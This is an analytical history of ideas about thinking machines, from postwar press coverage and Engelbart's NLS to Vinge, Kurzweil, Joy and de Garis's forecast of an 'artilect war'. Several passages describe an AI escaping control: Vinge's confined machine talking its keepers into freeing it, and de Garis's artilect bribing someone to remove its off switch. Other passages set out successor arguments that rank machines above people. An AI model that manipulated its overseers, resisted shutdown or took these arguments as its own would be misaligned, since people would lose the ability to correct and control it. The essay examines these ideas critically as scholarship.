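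They found that writers often described machines in words normally used for living things. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realising it. Five years later the mathematician John Kemeny wrote that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between people and machines. Editors sometimes played on the resulting double meanings. A 1971 New Scientist headline, "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", introduced a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

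Authors also tended to treat a machine's failings as problems that someone would soon solve. In 1964 one contributor to New Scientist was certain that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. A 1960 article proposed that AI might help to cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be seen as an error in the body's control system.

Both magazines also published sceptics. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would fill a skyscraper and need the power of Niagara to run it and the water of the falls to cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such objections helped keep the idea of the thinking machine alive, because the dispute attracted attention. In a later chapter, Ballatore and Natale apply the argument to the decades since. The claim is hard to test, because if belief and doubt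 both strengthen the idea, hardly anything in a magazine could count against it. Comparing the thinking machine with a technology that caused less argument would be more informative.

Their choice of magazines also limits what they can conclude about the press as a whole. They picked these two because both discussed the subject at length, and rejected others, including Popular Mechanics, that had too little about it. But to support their objection to Martin, they only need to show that prominent scientists encouraged the myth, and they give many examples.

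Engineers were already describing machines in human terms in 1946. Infostory's *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors and the Incredible Hype* (2018) quotes Waldemar Kaempffert's New York Times report on a meeting of electrical engineers, where the talk was "half electronics, half physiology". One scientist joked that an absent colleague could not bear to leave his new robot at home alone.

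By 1970 general-interest magazines were printing much graver remarks. Darrach (1970), in an article about a robot called Shaky, quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as saying that "man's limited mind" might not be able to control machines of immense intelligence. The article gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, which casts some doubt on the accuracy of the quotation, but it still shows what the public was reading.

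### Clarke's forecast on the BBC

British television viewers had heard an even bolder prediction from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in a BBC programme that NDTV dates to 21 September 1964. The programme opened with a model of a future society that General Motors was exhibiting at the World's Fair in New York. According to Open Culture's *In 1964, Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Internet, 3D Printers* (2014), Clarke warned that an accurate prophet would sound so absurd that everyone would laugh at him, and then made his own predictions.

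In a passage about computers transcribed in *Quote Origin* (O'Toole, 2026), Clarke called the electronic brains of the day "complete morons" but expected them to start thinking within another generation and eventually to "completely outthink their makers". He predicted that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world would be machines. He did not find this depressing. Modern people had replaced the Neanderthals and presumably improved on them, he said, and they should regard it as a privilege to be "stepping stones to higher things". He thought biological evolution had about come to an end and mechanical evolution would be thousands of times faster.

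Clarke presented the successor position to a general audience a year before Good published his full argument for an intelligence explosion. Unlike Good, he did not explain in this passage how machines would surpass people, and he did not make the good outcome depend on their being docile. By describing the change as the next stage of evolution, Clarke made it sound inevitable. His comparison leaves out that people could decide not to build the machines, a choice the Neanderthals did not have about modern humans, whom they did not design.

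The documentary *The AI Doc* has since reused the broadcast. Its later fame does not show that it changed many minds in 1964.

### Lee's two attitudes

In 1963 the researcher Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans about what they believed and felt about computers. He published the results in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. He found two attitudes: that the computer was a beneficial tool, and that it was an awesome thinking machine.

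Martin lists five of the statements that expressed the second attitude:

- Computers can think as a human being thinks.
- They make people feel that machines can be smarter than they are.
- There is no limit to what these machines can do.
- "Electronic brain machines" are rather strange and frightening.
- They are so amazing that they stagger the imagination.

Only the fourth of these mentions fear. A person could agree with the other four out of admiration, so a high awe score does not necessarily mean hostility.

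Lee identified the attitudes by *factor analysis*, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, behind the answers to many questions. If people who agree that computers have no limits also tend to agree that computers can think, the two answers probably reflect something in common. In a simple version with two factors, the method treats each person's answer to a question as

answer = (*a* × tool attitude) + (*b* × awe attitude) + remainder

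The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, measure how strongly the question reflects each attitude. For a statement such as "there is no limit to what these machines can do", *b* would be large and *a* close to zero. The remainder is everything else that influenced the answer. The researcher names the factors after seeing which questions load on them, so "awesome thinking machine" is the researcher's interpretation of the answers, not a phrase the respondents chose.

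Lee's more surprising result was that the two attitudes were largely independent, so a person's view on one question was almost no guide to their view on the other. An office worker might value the computer that prepared the payroll and still find it uncanny. If opinion had run along a single line from enthusiasm to dread, few people who saw computers as useful tools would also have found them awesome or frightening. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of people regard computers as beneficial tools and 40 per cent regard them as awesome thinking machines. If the attitudes are independent, 24 per cent hold both (0.6 × 0.4), 36 per cent only the first, 16 per cent only the second, and 24 per cent neither.

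Some common forms of factor analysis make factors uncorrelated by design, so a lack of correlation between two factors can partly reflect the method. The more informative result is that the questions fell into two groups instead of forming a single scale from approval to disapproval.

This suggests that advertising by the computer industry could have persuaded people that computers were useful without making them less uneasy. But Lee compared different people at one time. Researchers would have had to question people before and after a campaign to find out whether it changed one attitude but not the other.

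*The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) reported on a survey of computer users, some of whom feared that thinking and the aesthetic appeal of science would suffer. The heaviest users were nevertheless the most convinced that they would use computers more.

Martin attributes the awesome-thinking-machine attitude largely to the press, because the statements in Lee's survey closely match the headlines of 1946. One reason for the match is that the survey itself used the term "electronic brain machines". Lee's interviews also took place seventeen years after the headlines, and by then people had met computers in many other ways. The Independent's *Cleaning up with Univacs* notes that the 1952 presidential election gave the public its first sight of an "electronic brain". In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a computer fires a whole research department and the head of the television network. Some people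 may already have been in awe of machines and sought out stories that suited them. Without a comparable survey from before February 1946, or a comparison of people who did and did not see the coverage, nobody can tell how much the newspapers contributed.

Later surveys, in 1971, 1981 and 1991, still found what Martin calls a significant number of people with this attitude. According to Natale and Ballatore's summary of her 1993 article, she argued that the myth lost some of its credibility as computers entered workplaces and daily life in the early 1970s. This fits the idea that people rely on the press most when they have no experience of their own, but the surveys do not rule out other explanations. Pollsters can measure how attitudes have changed up to the present only if they ask the same questions.

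Martin thinks the myth may have made workers slower to accept computers, but she also credits the excitement over ENIAC with helping computers spread. Both could be true, since the people who bought computers were rarely the people who worked beside them. In the decade after the announcement, the number of electronic computers grew from two to more than 200, in 15 countries. The historian William Aspray attributed this growth to scientific and commercial factors. Martin adds public enthusiasm, but she does not separate its effect from demand by laboratories and companies that needed to do a lot of arithmetic.

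## Personal computing and the singularity, 1968 to 2005

In 1962 Engelbart had to illustrate his argument with an imaginary typewriter and a pencil tied to a brick. By 1968 he had a working system. On 9 December that year, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he sat at a console on the stage of the Civic Auditorium in San Francisco and spent 90 minutes operating a computer 30 miles away at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Superhuman machines remained only a forecast for the rest of the century.

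### Engelbart's demonstration

The system was called NLS, for "oN-Line System". A projector put Engelbart's display on a screen 22 feet wide, according to *Doug's 1968 Demo* (Engelbart and English, 1968), the outline he used on stage. He edited text with two-letter commands and followed links from one piece of information to another. He also held a video conference with a colleague at the laboratory while they shared a screen. He pointed at words with a mouse, which his group had invented and which had done better than a light pen and a joystick in their tests of speed and accuracy.

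Most of NLS was for studying and rearranging documents. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) explains that it divided a text into numbered statements and arranged them as an outline. A user could choose to see only the main headings, the first line of each statement, or the statements in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation". Skilled users changed the view several times in as many seconds. Licklider had complained in 1960 that a computer's answer arrived long after anyone needed it, and NLS showed that a computer could respond while a person was still thinking.

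It is less clear whether NLS helped people think better. The researchers tested it on themselves. They wrote their plans, programs and reports on NLS and used what they learned to improve it, a method they called bootstrapping. This gave them quick feedback, but they were judging a system they had built, and they had no comparison group. For example, they reported that readers disliked the numbered outlines at first but later preferred them. The outlines may have helped, or readers may have just got used to them.

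Charles Irby, an engineer who watched Engelbart's demonstration from the audience, recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that he was "completely blown away". He went to find Engelbart's colleague Bill English to offer his help.

The idea of using computers to amplify thought spread slowly and in pieces. Rheingold (2000), in *Tools for Thought*, notes that it did not come from the mainstream computer industry. The mouse became a mass product only about twenty years after Engelbart invented it. Personal computers came without his other input device, a set of five keys that users pressed in combination, which took about five hours to learn. Engelbart had also wanted to raise the intelligence of groups, whereas the personal computer, which Steve Jobs of Apple called a "bicycle for the mind", mainly helped one person at a desk.

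### Two laboratories near Stanford

The journalist John Markoff built his history of computing, *Machines of Loving Grace*, around the contrast between two rival communities of engineers, which he describes in the extract *The Transhuman Condition* (Markoff, 2015). The computer scientist John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1962, and his colleagues wanted to build machines that could do what people do, while Engelbart, whose laboratory was nearby, wanted machines that would help people do it. In Markoff's view the two communities differed over ethics as well as technique, because engineers have to choose whether to design people into a system or out of it.

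When Engelbart showed his project at MIT, Marvin Minsky complained that he was wasting research money on a glorified word processor. In another story, which may be legend, Minsky told Engelbart that he was going to make machines intelligent and conscious, and Engelbart asked what Minsky was going to do for the people. The writer Kevin Kelly retold the exchange in 1994 and took Minsky's side.

Markoff's best example is the programmer Bill Duvall. He worked at SRI on Shakey, the robot that had impressed the press, and found that it stood motionless for minutes before each move and often broke down. He moved down the hall to join Engelbart, and on 29 October 1969 he connected NLS to a computer in Los Angeles, the first link in the network that became the internet. Terry Winograd made a similar change later. He had written a well-known language program at MIT, but in the 1980s the philosophers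 Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle helped persuade him that intelligent machines had real limits, and he left the field.

Both men changed sides, which suggests that the division was real, but other careers fit it less well. Jeff Rulifson was the lead programmer of NLS and spoke at the 1968 demonstration. *Guide to the Jeff Rulifson papers* (Doub, Hayden and Lott, 2015) records that while he was in Engelbart's group he also helped to develop QA4, a programming language for artificial intelligence, and worked on question-answering systems. Engelbart and English saw artificial intelligence as a missing part of an augmentation system. They had written that a question-answering service would undoubtedly help people study documents, and that they did not have one.

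Larry Tesler moved in the opposite direction, from artificial intelligence to personal computing. From 1968 to 1973 he did AI research at McCarthy's laboratory, where, according to his *CV*, he also designed a language for formatting documents. He later prototyped a page-layout program and worked on an early portable computer. These careers show that someone could belong to both camps at once, but they are too few to show how often people crossed between them.

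The two camps also shared a funder, the US Defense Department. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supported Engelbart for twelve years from 1963, and Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, notes that the department also paid for McCarthy's laboratory. The Conversation's *In 1968, computers got personal* adds that Engelbart's demonstration inspired a computing culture that distrusted government, although only government had been willing to fund him.

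Tools are even harder to assign to one camp. Shakey's designers developed a method for finding the shortest route between two points, and phones now use descendants of it to give drivers directions. Larry Page, a Google founder whom Winograd had advised, developed the company's original search algorithm. It ranked web pages by pooling the judgements of people who had linked to them. Although a machine does the ranking, Markoff calls the algorithm perhaps the most powerful example of human augmentation in history.

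Markoff concedes much of this. In a 2016 Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, he said that the technologies that extend people's abilities can also displace them, and that several leading AI researchers regard Engelbart as their hero. Software that lets one accountant do the work of three amplifies that accountant's abilities, but the employer decides what happens to the other two. Markoff's division describes the engineers' aims well, but it is much less useful for understanding who they were, who paid them, or how their inventions affected other people's jobs.

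### Weizenbaum's forbidden tasks

Joseph Weizenbaum objected to artificial intelligence from inside the field. At MIT in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what people typed and turning their statements into questions. He was appalled that people felt they were having real conversations with it. Some psychiatrists thought an improved version could treat several hundred patients an hour.

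In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that even if a computer could sentence a criminal or treat a patient, people should not let it, because those tasks call for respect and understanding from someone who has lived a human life. McCarthy had asked him what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer, but Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He distinguished between deciding, which can follow from calculation, and choosing, which requires judgement and makes someone responsible.

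Critics can reply that a patient with no access to a therapist may prefer a machine to nothing, and that human judges are sometimes tired or prejudiced. Those replies are stronger where the result matters most than where people also want another person to hear them. The argument also applies to both camps, since a machine that advises a judge who is nominally in charge could take over the judgement as thoroughly as one that replaced the judge.

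### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no reason to keep any task for people. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as descendants that would inherit humanity's culture instead of its genes and eventually outgrow humanity. Arthur C. Clarke had told BBC viewers much the same in 1964, but Moravec gave a timetable. He estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled this up to the whole brain, and compared the result with the falling price of computer power. Most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted his estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years.

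Moravec also suggested a way for people to join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, until the patient's mind ran entirely on the machine. He thought that if the patient noticed no change at any stage, the same person had survived. An obvious objection is that a simulation would report no change whether or not the patient had survived, so its report isn't evidence of survival.

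Calling the machines children makes their succession sound natural, because most parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better. But parents do not normally expect to be the last of their kind. The comparison also supports the successor position only for readers who already regard the machines as family, and many people who would make sacrifices for their own children would feel no such tie to a company's product.

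### Vinge's easier road

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the forecast its best-known name. He had used "singularity" in print in 1983. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas he meant the arrival of minds greater than human ones. In a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways it could happen:

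- Engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He based his forecast on the steady improvement in hardware, but acknowledged that developing the software would probably involve many false starts. Machines therefore might not become self-aware until well after their hardware was more powerful than the brain.

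Vinge did not think anyone could stop the singularity. He argued that each advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned such work would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be kept locked up. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have a year to plan for every 32 seconds of theirs, and sooner or later it could offer them "helpful advice" that would set it free. Strict built-in rules might make a machine safe, but he expected that they would also make it less capable and that rivals would build machines without them.

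Vinge also held that people could not foresee what would follow, any more than animals could foresee human civilisation. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with him whether such minds would be beyond understanding. His own argument suggests they would be at least partly understandable, because he predicted with some confidence that a confined machine would try to get out.

The most original part of the paper is about intelligence amplification, which Vinge called IA. He thought it "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI" because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. Engineers could build on that mind without having to work out how it functions and then make another from scratch. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

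Some of his proposals would have suited Engelbart. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted decision-makers to guide the programs that advised them. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did. Other proposals would connect computers directly to the brain or nerves. A brain link carrying only 100 bits a second could help stroke victims who would otherwise choose words from menus. The optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes with great precision. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

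Engelbart's system was limited by its user's basic abilities, and Vinge later proposed ways to remove that limit. His proposals are also a different kind of project, because raising an animal with electrodes in its brain alters its mind, whereas a chess player with a computer is using a tool. Vinge grouped the two because both led to superhuman intelligence, and for that reason he recommended some projects that were less immediately useful than ordinary interface design. Engelbart saw amplification as a way for people to solve their problems, while Vinge made it one of several routes to the singularity, the event that would end the human era. In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he still listed amplification among those routes, perhaps as the "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces.

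Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer as well as easier than building a machine mind, since people would take part in the change themselves. He ended up sure only that it gave them more options. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people had evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. He also doubted that individuals would survive in any familiar sense, because minds that communicated fast enough could copy and merge parts of themselves. Wiener had worried that people would give a machine the wrong purpose, but amplification might also change the people who choose the purpose beyond recognition.

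### Kurzweil's doublings

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who pioneered machines that read printed text, turned the hardware trend into a general law. He developed it in books published in 1990 and 1999 and most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he accepted that every technology's progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. But he argued that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially. He called this the law of accelerating returns and traced it back through the evolution of brains and the origin of life to the Big Bang. He expected it to lead to the singularity in the mid-2040s, when human and artificial intelligence would fuse.

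Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil* gives the usual example of such growth, the doubling of transistors on a chip every 18 months. If computing power for a given price doubles at that rate, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t* / 1.5)

According to Salvo's *Better Than Human*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a $1,000 computer would have the hardware capacity of 1,000 human brains. If capacity doubled every 18 months, it would double 16 times between 2005 and 2029, a 65,536-fold increase. For the prediction to come true at that rate, a $1,000 computer in 2005 would already have needed about one sixty-fifth of a brain's capacity. If capacity doubled every year, the 2005 computer would have needed less than one sixteen-thousandth, and Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up.

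So the forecast depends heavily on how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed widely about that. At the 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The estimates differ by about 23 doublings, or 35 years. On Kurzweil's scale that would only delay the singularity, though the delay would be long for someone hoping to live to see it.

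The arithmetic does not support the next step, from capacity to intelligence, because it measures how many operations a computer can perform for the money, not whether anyone knows which operations to perform. Cheap computing does help people find out, because they can try more methods on more data. Markoff credits much of the later progress in AI to falling hardware costs and a move from symbolic logic to statistical learning. Sceptics have also misjudged the pace. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, recalls an MIT scientist who said in 2014 that computers were at least twenty years from interpreting images by themselves, a month before Google released a program that did it.

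Merging people with computers also requires advances that faster chips alone cannot provide. Kurzweil proposed sending billions of tiny robots through the bloodstream to connect the brain to computers. Somebody would have to invent the robots, show they were safe and persuade people to accept them, and the brain would have to make sense of what the computers sent it. Clinical trials take time however fast the computers are. The reviewer, Sam Kean, made the same point about farming when he wrote that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes".

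Even a successful merger might not leave much of the person. If a merged mind began as half brain and half machine, and the machine half doubled every 18 months while the brain stayed the same, the brain would supply less than a thousandth of the whole after 15 years. Kurzweil welcomed this. He thought people would still be themselves when most of their thinking was no longer biological, so he could promise that machines would not leave people behind. But his merger would make people superintelligent by making them mostly machine, and anyone who wanted amplification to keep human judgement in charge has reason to hesitate.

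The physicist Neil Gershenfeld said that Kurzweil takes steps and principles everyone accepts and reaches conclusions nobody accepts. Sound arguments can have strange conclusions, so this does not refute Kurzweil. His argument is weakest where it assumes that a new S-curve will always begin in time. The historian Henry Adams made a similar assumption in 1904, when he extrapolated from the doubling of coal output. He later predicted that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil also called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Fisher and Severini report that many of his critics accuse him of going beyond science there and arguing from something closer to religion.

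### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously and was horrified. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a designed germ or a tiny robot could multiply, and a small group might make one without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Joy had spent his career making software tools, and he wondered whether he was helping to build the technology that would replace humanity.

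Joy called for *relinquishment*, meaning giving up research too dangerous to pursue. Vinge had already argued that this could not work. Joy answered that it had already happened. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and an international treaty banning them followed. But the example also supports Vinge, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. A weapon is also easier to ban than a technology that people want for medicine or office work.

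Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that he accepted the dangers but opposed giving up whole fields of research. He argued that doing so would require governments to have totalitarian powers, drive the work underground to the least responsible people, and deprive everyone else of cures and defences. He was willing to give up narrower things, such as tiny machines that could reproduce in the wild. That narrows the disagreement to where to draw the line and who could enforce it. It also makes the singularity seem less inevitable, since people who can refuse to build one kind of machine could perhaps refuse to build another.

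John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid thought Joy and Kurzweil both made the mistake of tracing where the technology was heading while leaving out the society around it. Laws, markets and public protest change what people build, as the makers of genetically modified food had recently discovered. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is certain, but a weaker one to Joy, who was trying to start that kind of protest.

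The AI researcher Eric Horvitz later felt that his field owed Joy an answer, and in 2009 he brought leading colleagues together to discuss it. They agreed, Robohub reports, that the kind of scenario Joy had described was not an immediate worry. But Joy had asked whether people should give up certain research before it became dangerous, and the answer depends less on how near the danger is than on whether they could still stop once it was close.

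## The dispute over godlike machines, 2000 to 2012

Bill Joy hoped people would agree to stop before they built dangerous machines, but Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, expected a world war over building them. De Garis (1990) had published a first version of the idea in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, ten years before Joy's article. He predicted brain-like computers with millions or even billions of artificial neurons within one or two generations, and thought they would raise the main political issue of the next century.

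De Garis (2001) argued in *The Artilect War*, a draft he published as a book in 2005, that machines he called artilects could be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. He predicted that humanity would split between those who wanted to build artilects and those who would kill to prevent it, and that a war between the two sides late in the twenty-first century would kill billions of people. De Garis sympathized with both sides. He would have been proud to be called the father of the artificial brain, but he had a recurrent nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants.

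### From atoms to artilects

De Garis began with how fast a machine might run. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, each carrying about ten bits a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits a second in all. He expected chip makers to go on shrinking their circuits until about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit. An object the size of an apple contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, the object would process

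10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits a second

That is 10²³ times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would be much faster still. De Garis calculated that it could do as much processing in one second as 10³⁰ people do in their lifetimes.

Heat is a serious obstacle. At room temperature, a computer must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit it erases. An apple-sized machine that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would release about seventeen times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a machine would explode, so he relied on reversible computing, which calculates without erasing anything. But to give off no more heat than an old light bulb, the machine could erase a bit in only about one operation in 30 million billion. He also expected quantum computers to do an astronomical number of calculations at once. But reading the answer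 gives only one result, so physicists know how to get a large advantage from these computers only on certain problems.

Like Kurzweil, de Garis still had to explain how faster computers would become intelligent. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, he acknowledged that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's estimated processing rate but still far from intelligent. He expected molecule-sized robots to explore the brain and reveal how its circuits work, after which engineers would copy those circuits. In the book, he argued that this must be possible because nature already does it when molecules from a pregnant woman's food assemble themselves into a conscious being. The example supports the claim that matter can be arranged to think, but it doesn't show when people will learn how to do it or give any reason to believe that intelligence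 keeps increasing in step with processing speed.

His views on how engineers would build artilects have held up better. He thought a brain was too complicated for anyone to design, so he used what he called *evolutionary engineering*. A program makes random changes to a neural network, tests the results, keeps the best and repeats the process. The engineer only needs to know how well a network scores, and usually doesn't learn how it works. Most engineers later trained their networks by adjusting the connections step by step to reduce errors instead, but they too built systems whose inner workings nobody had designed.

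De Garis concluded that nobody could guarantee that an artilect would behave well. When correspondents proposed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, he answered that builders cannot write such rules into a network they do not understand. Others proposed an off switch. He replied that an intelligent machine might bribe someone to remove it, for example with a cure for cancer, and that switching off a network the whole economy depended on could cause mass unemployment and hunger. These are good reasons to doubt a guarantee, but they do not show that an artilect would want to harm anyone, and de Garis claimed only that people could not rule it out.

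### What a greater mind is worth

De Garis called people who favoured building artilects Cosmists, because he expected them to look at the question from the point of view of the cosmos. They would find human concerns trivial in a universe with billions of galaxies, and would want to create immortal beings able to explore it. Many would also have religious feelings that no traditional religion could satisfy, as he did himself. He thought Christianity and Islam incompatible with science, and was deeply moved when he realised that Cosmism could be a "scientist's religion".

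He added that human curiosity, a huge robot industry and military rivalry between the United States and China would make artilects very hard to stop. These pressures may explain why people would build artilects, but they are not reasons to want them.

To show what would be lost without artilects, de Garis imagined an extraterrestrial visiting Earth three billion years ago, when it had only single-celled life. The visitor alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, and plants, animals and Beethoven never exist. Most people would call this a tragedy, although the rise of larger creatures was bad for the many bacteria they ate. De Garis thought that preventing artilects would be a similar tragedy, even if people can no more imagine what artilects would create than a mouse can study relativity.

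The story is persuasive partly because everyone who hears it is descended from those bacteria. But it omits that bacteria have no plans or attachments to lose, and that they did not die out when animals appeared. The story therefore supports adding a greater form of life to the world, which is much easier to accept than replacing the people already in it.

The appeal to the size of the universe has a different weakness, which is that it applies to artilects too. De Garis wrote that the universe would not care if humanity disappeared. By that standard, failing to build artilects would not matter either, since even an artilect the size of an asteroid is tiny beside a galaxy. Cosmists therefore need another standard of value, and they use intelligence. De Garis expected the most extreme Cosmists to rate one artilect above a trillion trillion people.

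Few people apply that standard to one another. Hospitals, for example, do not let one patient die because another is better at physics. A Cosmist might reply that an artilect would also have far richer experiences, so more good would exist in total. That reply assumes the machine is conscious, and it faces an objection that the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974 against adding up happiness. He imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from everything than people do that sacrificing them to it would always increase total happiness. Some philosophers accept such conclusions, but most treat them as evidence that something is wrong with adding up happiness in this way.

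De Garis did not hold the extreme view himself. When asked whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die, he said he would have to search his heart. He described himself as publicly opposed to artilects and privately in favour, and said he was warning people so that they could choose. He kept building artificial brains because he thought that dangerous ones were decades away and that useful robots would come first. This is hard to reconcile with his own forecast that the industry will be almost impossible to stop once millions of jobs depend on it. If he was right, he spent years enlarging the industry when it would have been easiest to stop.

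### The case for forbidding them

De Garis called the future opponents of artilects Terrans, from the Latin for earth. Their main argument would be that an artilect might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes. One correspondent objected that humans had surpassed apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis replied by pointing to how humans treat cows and pigs, and said that Terrans would accept no risk with the whole species at stake. They would also resent the Cosmists for endangering people who had never agreed to it. Moving the experiments to a distant planet would not help, since the artilects could come back.

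The complaint about consent is hard to answer, because nobody can limit the risk of extinction to volunteers. The demand for zero risk is less convincing. De Garis expected Terrans to reason that killing a few million Cosmists was justified if it saved billions. But he also expected the Cosmists to be armed and ready, and the resulting war to kill billions. A Terran who believed his forecast would have a strong reason to try inspections and treaties first. De Garis expected an international ban, which he thought countries with large robot industries might resist at first but every country would probably accept eventually. He thought the most committed Cosmists would continue in secret despite the ban, and catching them might require spying on people's basements.

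### Why merging might not bring peace

The obvious compromise was for people to become artilects themselves. De Garis called those who wanted this Cyborgs, and later Cyborgists. Some of them hoped that if everyone changed gradually, there would be no separate race of machines to fight over. De Garis called this idea naive for several reasons.

De Garis argued that merging people with machines would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, and many people would refuse to change. As in Kurzweil's merger, very little of the person would be left. By de Garis's figures, a few cubic centimetres of artilect material in the skull would outperform the brain by more than a billion trillion times. He asked his readers to imagine a young mother who adds a piece the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. The child would look the same but would spend almost none of its mental capacity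 on human thoughts, and he said that in effect she would have killed it. Terrans would see an "artilect in human disguise", and they would become more fearful because they could not tell such people from ordinary ones by looking.

He was right that merging would not remove the conflict entirely. Even a partial change could give some people great power over the rest, and Vinge had heard a similar warning about a sinister elite. But a compromise can prevent a war without converting everyone, as long as it leaves too few people willing to fight. People who have implants, or whose children or friends do, are less likely to support exterminating everyone who has them.

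The sugar-grain example also assumes that an ordinary brain becomes an overwhelming one in a single step. De Garis conceded to a correspondent that there would be a transition phase in which the human and machine parts contributed about equally. By the account in his 2008 paper, the war would have to start at roughly this point, because he expected the Terrans to strike before artilects and advanced cyborgs became too strong to defeat. The cyborgs would then still be largely human. Terrans might attack them for what they could become, but it would be harder to rally people behind that cause than behind a war on aliens in disguise.

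De Garis was less sure about this than his word "naive" suggests. His list of ways humanity might escape catastrophe included one in which becoming a cyborg proves so attractive that no Terrans remain. He found this one harder to judge than the others, and thought millions or even billions of people would try implants once they saw their friends benefit. He still expected that people who refused implants would be afraid. He had not changed his mind by 2012, when Singularity Weblog's interview page *Hugo de Garis on AI* described the Terrans as going to war against both Cosmists and Cyborgists.

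### The forecast of a war

In the book, household robots improve every year until their owners become uneasy. Then something goes wrong, such as a robot poisoning a family or military machines escaping control. Governments ban further research and the Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, where they build artilects and weapons. The Terrans find out and the two sides threaten each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, until war breaks out. The 2008 version has no asteroid colony. Instead, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin a purge on Earth, for which the Cosmists have prepared. De Garis presented these scenarios as examples and said the details did not matter much.

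He was more confident about the number of deaths. In his 2008 paper, he plotted one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and arrived at billions of deaths, which he called *gigadeath*.

The forecast depends on how deaths are assumed to grow. If they grew by a constant percentage each year from 1815 to 1945, the trend would lead to a war with roughly 5 to 20 billion deaths in 2095, and the upper figure is more than twice the number of people now alive. If they grew by a constant number each year, the forecast would be about 100 to 200 million. Three wars are too few to tell which is right, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. His totals for the past are also uncertain. The paper puts political deaths in the twentieth century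 at about 300 million, while *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the same theme, puts them at about 200 million. Nuclear weapons make a war with billions of deaths possible, but a trend in past deaths does not show that people will fight one over artilects.

De Garis's evidence that they would came from votes at the end of his lectures. He had expected about a tenth of each audience to favour building artilects, but the vote was usually close to even, and it stayed so when he put more emphasis on the horrors of the war and the Terran arguments. People who attend lectures on artificial brains are not a cross-section of the public, and he did not report how many voted. His own explanation of the result also counts against a war. He thought that most listeners were divided within themselves, as he was, and people who can see both sides are usually more reluctant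 to fight than fanatics are.

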